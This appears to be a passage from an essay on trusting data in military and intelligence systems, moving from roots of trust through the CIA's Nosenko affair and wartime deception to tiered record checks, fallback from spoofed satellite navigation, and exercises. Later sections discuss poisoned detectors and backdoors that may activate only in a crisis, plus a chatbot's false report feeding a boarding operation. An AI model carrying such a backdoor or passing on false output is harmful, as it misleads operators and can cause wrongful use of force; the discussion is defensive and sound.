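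Engineers call this starting point the root of trust. They can make it safer, for instance by requiring three of five officials to approve each use of the authority's key, so that one corrupt official can't issue false certificates. But the service still trusts the group and the device that counts the approvals.

Statistical tests also depend on something trusted. Drift monitors rely on their reference batch, and Baweja's timing check relied on the receiver's known position. If an adversary corrupted either, the test would reject good data and accept bad data. In practice, zero trust therefore means trusting a few things that the service can watch closely. The CIA once used a person as its trusted reference, with bad results.

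### The defector whom no evidence could clear

Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected in 1964. He claimed to have handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and said the KGB had never recruited Oswald. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned the Americans to expect false defectors. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, believed Golitsyn, and senior officers in the CIA's Soviet division concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive them. The CIA held Nosenko without trial for more than three years.

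According to MuckRock, CIA officers wrote down possibilities that included faking a confession and secretly executing him. The agency left these details out of the version of its internal study that it gave to Congress.

Part of that study, which John Hart wrote in 1976 and the CIA (2019) later released, explains how the suspicion sustained itself. Nosenko proposed that the CIA try to recruit two of his friends, Vladimir Suslov at the United Nations in New York and Vasiliy Vakhrushev in Paris. Other sources had independently suggested that both men might be open to recruitment, which would normally have strengthened the leads. But a division memorandum of July 1964 treated the other reports about Suslov as support for the suspicion that the KGB was offering him to the CIA.

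Hart concluded that the theory had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation". If one hidden authority in Moscow might control every Soviet source, no two sources can be assumed to be independent, so agreement between them can't confirm a report.

In terms of probability, suppose a genuine defector's leads check out 80 percent of the time. If an analyst believes that a KGB plant's leads would also check out 80 percent of the time, a confirmed lead leaves the odds unchanged. If she believes the figure for a plant is 90 percent, every confirmed lead makes her more suspicious. That can be a consistent position, but only if a failed lead makes her less suspicious, because

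P(plant) = P(plant | confirmed) · P(confirmed) + P(plant | not confirmed) · P(not confirmed)

An analyst's belief before a check is a weighted average of what she would believe after each of its two possible results, so the two results can't both raise it. In the case of the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko, inconsistencies in his story counted against him, and so did confirmation of his leads. These aren't exact opposites, but it is hard to think of anything he could have said that would have counted in his favour.

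Golitsyn became the root of trust, because Angleton used him to judge other Soviet defectors and volunteers. Golitsyn "found them all wanting", according to another CIA history. Hart noted that nobody had given Golitsyn himself a psychological test. The division also had no written criteria for deciding whether a defector was genuine. Angleton preferred speaking to writing, and his staff never produced a complete report on the conspiracy they feared, so other analysts couldn't examine the evidence for it.

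Richards Heuer, a CIA officer later known for his work on how analysts reason, compared the methods each side used in *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987). Some officers started from the KGB's motive for a deception, while others looked for anomalies in Nosenko's story. Some used a "litmus test", comparing him with a source they already trusted, often Golitsyn. Cost accounting meant considering whether the KGB would have given away so much real information to support a lie. Heuer's own approach, the predictive test, was to work out what each theory implied about evidence that would appear later. He concluded that Nosenko was genuine, as the CIA had by then.

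The argument that the KGB would not have sacrificed so many agents to plant a false defector is strong in Nosenko's case. Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer who had defended Nosenko since the 1960s, credited him with identifying 73 past, present or potential American agents for the KGB and 97 other foreign suspects, according to The Washington Times (2023). McCoy was a partisan in the dispute, and "potential" may cover people who never spied. But even a much lower count would have been a serious loss for the KGB.

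The CIA probably also lost other sources because of the affair. Hart found that almost all the human sources who gave the agency strategic intelligence on the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1970 had volunteered. One of them, Oleg Penkovsky, had such trouble getting anyone to listen that he wrote to the Queen and President Eisenhower. A rule that treats volunteers as probable plants therefore tends to reject the best sources. Hart was a severe critic and had little time to search the case files. He admitted that nobody knows how many agents the CIA lost this way.

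Taking a position could also be risky for an officer. Heuer feared that his stance on Nosenko would stop his advancement in operations, according to *Remembering Richards J Heuer*.

### Suspicion that would have helped

Angleton had some reason to fear a great deception. His friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. In 1962 the Soviet Union hid its missiles from the United States for weeks, and Hansen describes elaborate efforts to conceal the shipments and mislead American leaders about their purpose. An analyst who took Soviet assurances at face value would have been badly wrong.

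During the Second World War, a theory much like Angleton's was true. Britain controlled virtually all of the German agents on British territory. One of them was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who German officers believed ran a large network of informants. Three days after the Normandy landings in June 1944, he told them that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks. A German officer who looked for confirmation would have found it, because other British-controlled agents and false radio traffic supported the same story.

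That officer should have suspected that a single authority controlled his sources, and looked for evidence that Britain couldn't control, such as aerial photographs good enough to show that much of the army supposedly waiting opposite Calais didn't exist. The CIA's suspicion of Nosenko did harm mainly because it also discredited the evidence that could have tested that suspicion.

In his later book, *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer advised analysts not to reject the possibility of deception until they had disproved it or had at least searched systematically for evidence and found none. This gives analysts a point at which they can stop searching. Engineers can set a similar point for a model or a sensor by writing down, before they start checking it, what result would clear it, such as 50 detections in a row confirmed by a trusted aircraft.

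### Stricter checks for more dangerous uses

A service can't fully check a million records a day, but it uses some in ways that would make an error more harmful. It could check those records more thoroughly.

| Use of the record | Check before use | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Background map of ship traffic | Automatic tests | Show the record, marked as doubtful |
| Training example | Signature or traceable source, and two matching labels | Keep it out of the training set |
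| Intelligence report | An analyst reads the original source | Include it only with the doubt stated |
| Strike or boarding | A different kind of sensor confirms it, and a named officer reviews it | Wait, unless a commander accepts the risk |

This saves effort, but an adversary can exploit it by planting a record where the checks are light and hoping that someone later uses it for something more serious. The false report about the Chinese ship started as a chatbot's answer to one analyst and ended up supporting a boarding operation. The service should therefore recheck a record each time someone puts it to a more dangerous use, whatever checks it passed on arrival.

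The last row is the hardest to follow because, if a missile may be a few minutes away, waiting for another sensor could do more harm than a false alarm. Planners need to decide in advance, for each such case, which precautions can start without confirmation. Moving a ship or sending people to shelters is much easier to reverse than firing.

Quarantine keeps doubtful records recoverable, but they are in effect deleted if nobody reviews them, and the test in the first example would add more than 70,000 records each week. Reviewers should begin with the records whose loss or acceptance would matter most, and return to older ones when new evidence appears. For example, an exile's report of missiles may seem worthless in August but match a satellite picture in October.

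### When to fall back

A system also needs another way to work when its operator stops trusting an input. On a drone, that can mean ignoring satellite positions and navigating with the inertial sensors alone. A good aircraft-grade inertial unit drifts by roughly one nautical mile (1.85 km) an hour. A spoofer who pulls the satellite position away by 1 metre per second causes an error of 3.6 km in an hour, so switching to the inertial sensors is worthwhile. At 0.1 metres per second, the error is 360 metres, and switching makes it about five times as large.

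A false alarm is worse because it replaces a genuine position accurate to a few metres with one that may be wrong by nearly 2 km after an hour. An adversary who can trigger the alarm at will can cause this loss of accuracy without a convincing spoof. A good design would retry the satellite signal at intervals and use landmarks to limit the drift.

If a service suspects that a detector has been poisoned, it can return to a version that predates the doubtful data, but that version won't have been trained on the enemy's newest vehicles. People can take over only a small part of the work, and they may be out of practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI recommendations can erode operators' ability to make complex assessments themselves.

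Hershkovitz recommends that the people responsible for a mission assume some poisoning will occur and plan how to work under that uncertainty. Planning ahead makes sense because backdoors may activate only in a crisis, when there is no time to design a fallback. He also warns that if commanders can't tell whether a system's advice reflects reality, operations slow down and the adversary gains the initiative.

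Hershkovitz's assumption of "some" poisoning gives an operator no threshold for action. A watch officer who assumes that an unknown share of the data is false could use this to justify ignoring every alarm or rejecting every report. Hershkovitz could not have given a single number that suits both a traffic map and a missile warning, but each mission can work out its own. With the costs used earlier, an officer would accept a record with less than a 1 percent chance of being false, check it between 1 and 80 percent, and reject it above 80 percent. The drone might be instructed to stop using satellite positions when the estimated pull exceeds about half a metre per second, the speed at which the spoofing error overtakes the inertial drift.

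Exercises can test whether people follow such thresholds and whether the numbers are sound. Hershkovitz wants wargames in which AI outputs are plausible but unreliable, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for tests in realistic simulated ranges, including under time pressure. The organisers should count the true records that players reject as well as the false ones they accept. If the exercise counts only successful deceptions, players can get a perfect score by rejecting every record. To measure a false-rejection rate of around 5 percent to within 2 percentage points, they need about 460 true records.

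They also have to keep the exercise data off the live system, to avoid a repeat of NORAD's false alarm in 1979.
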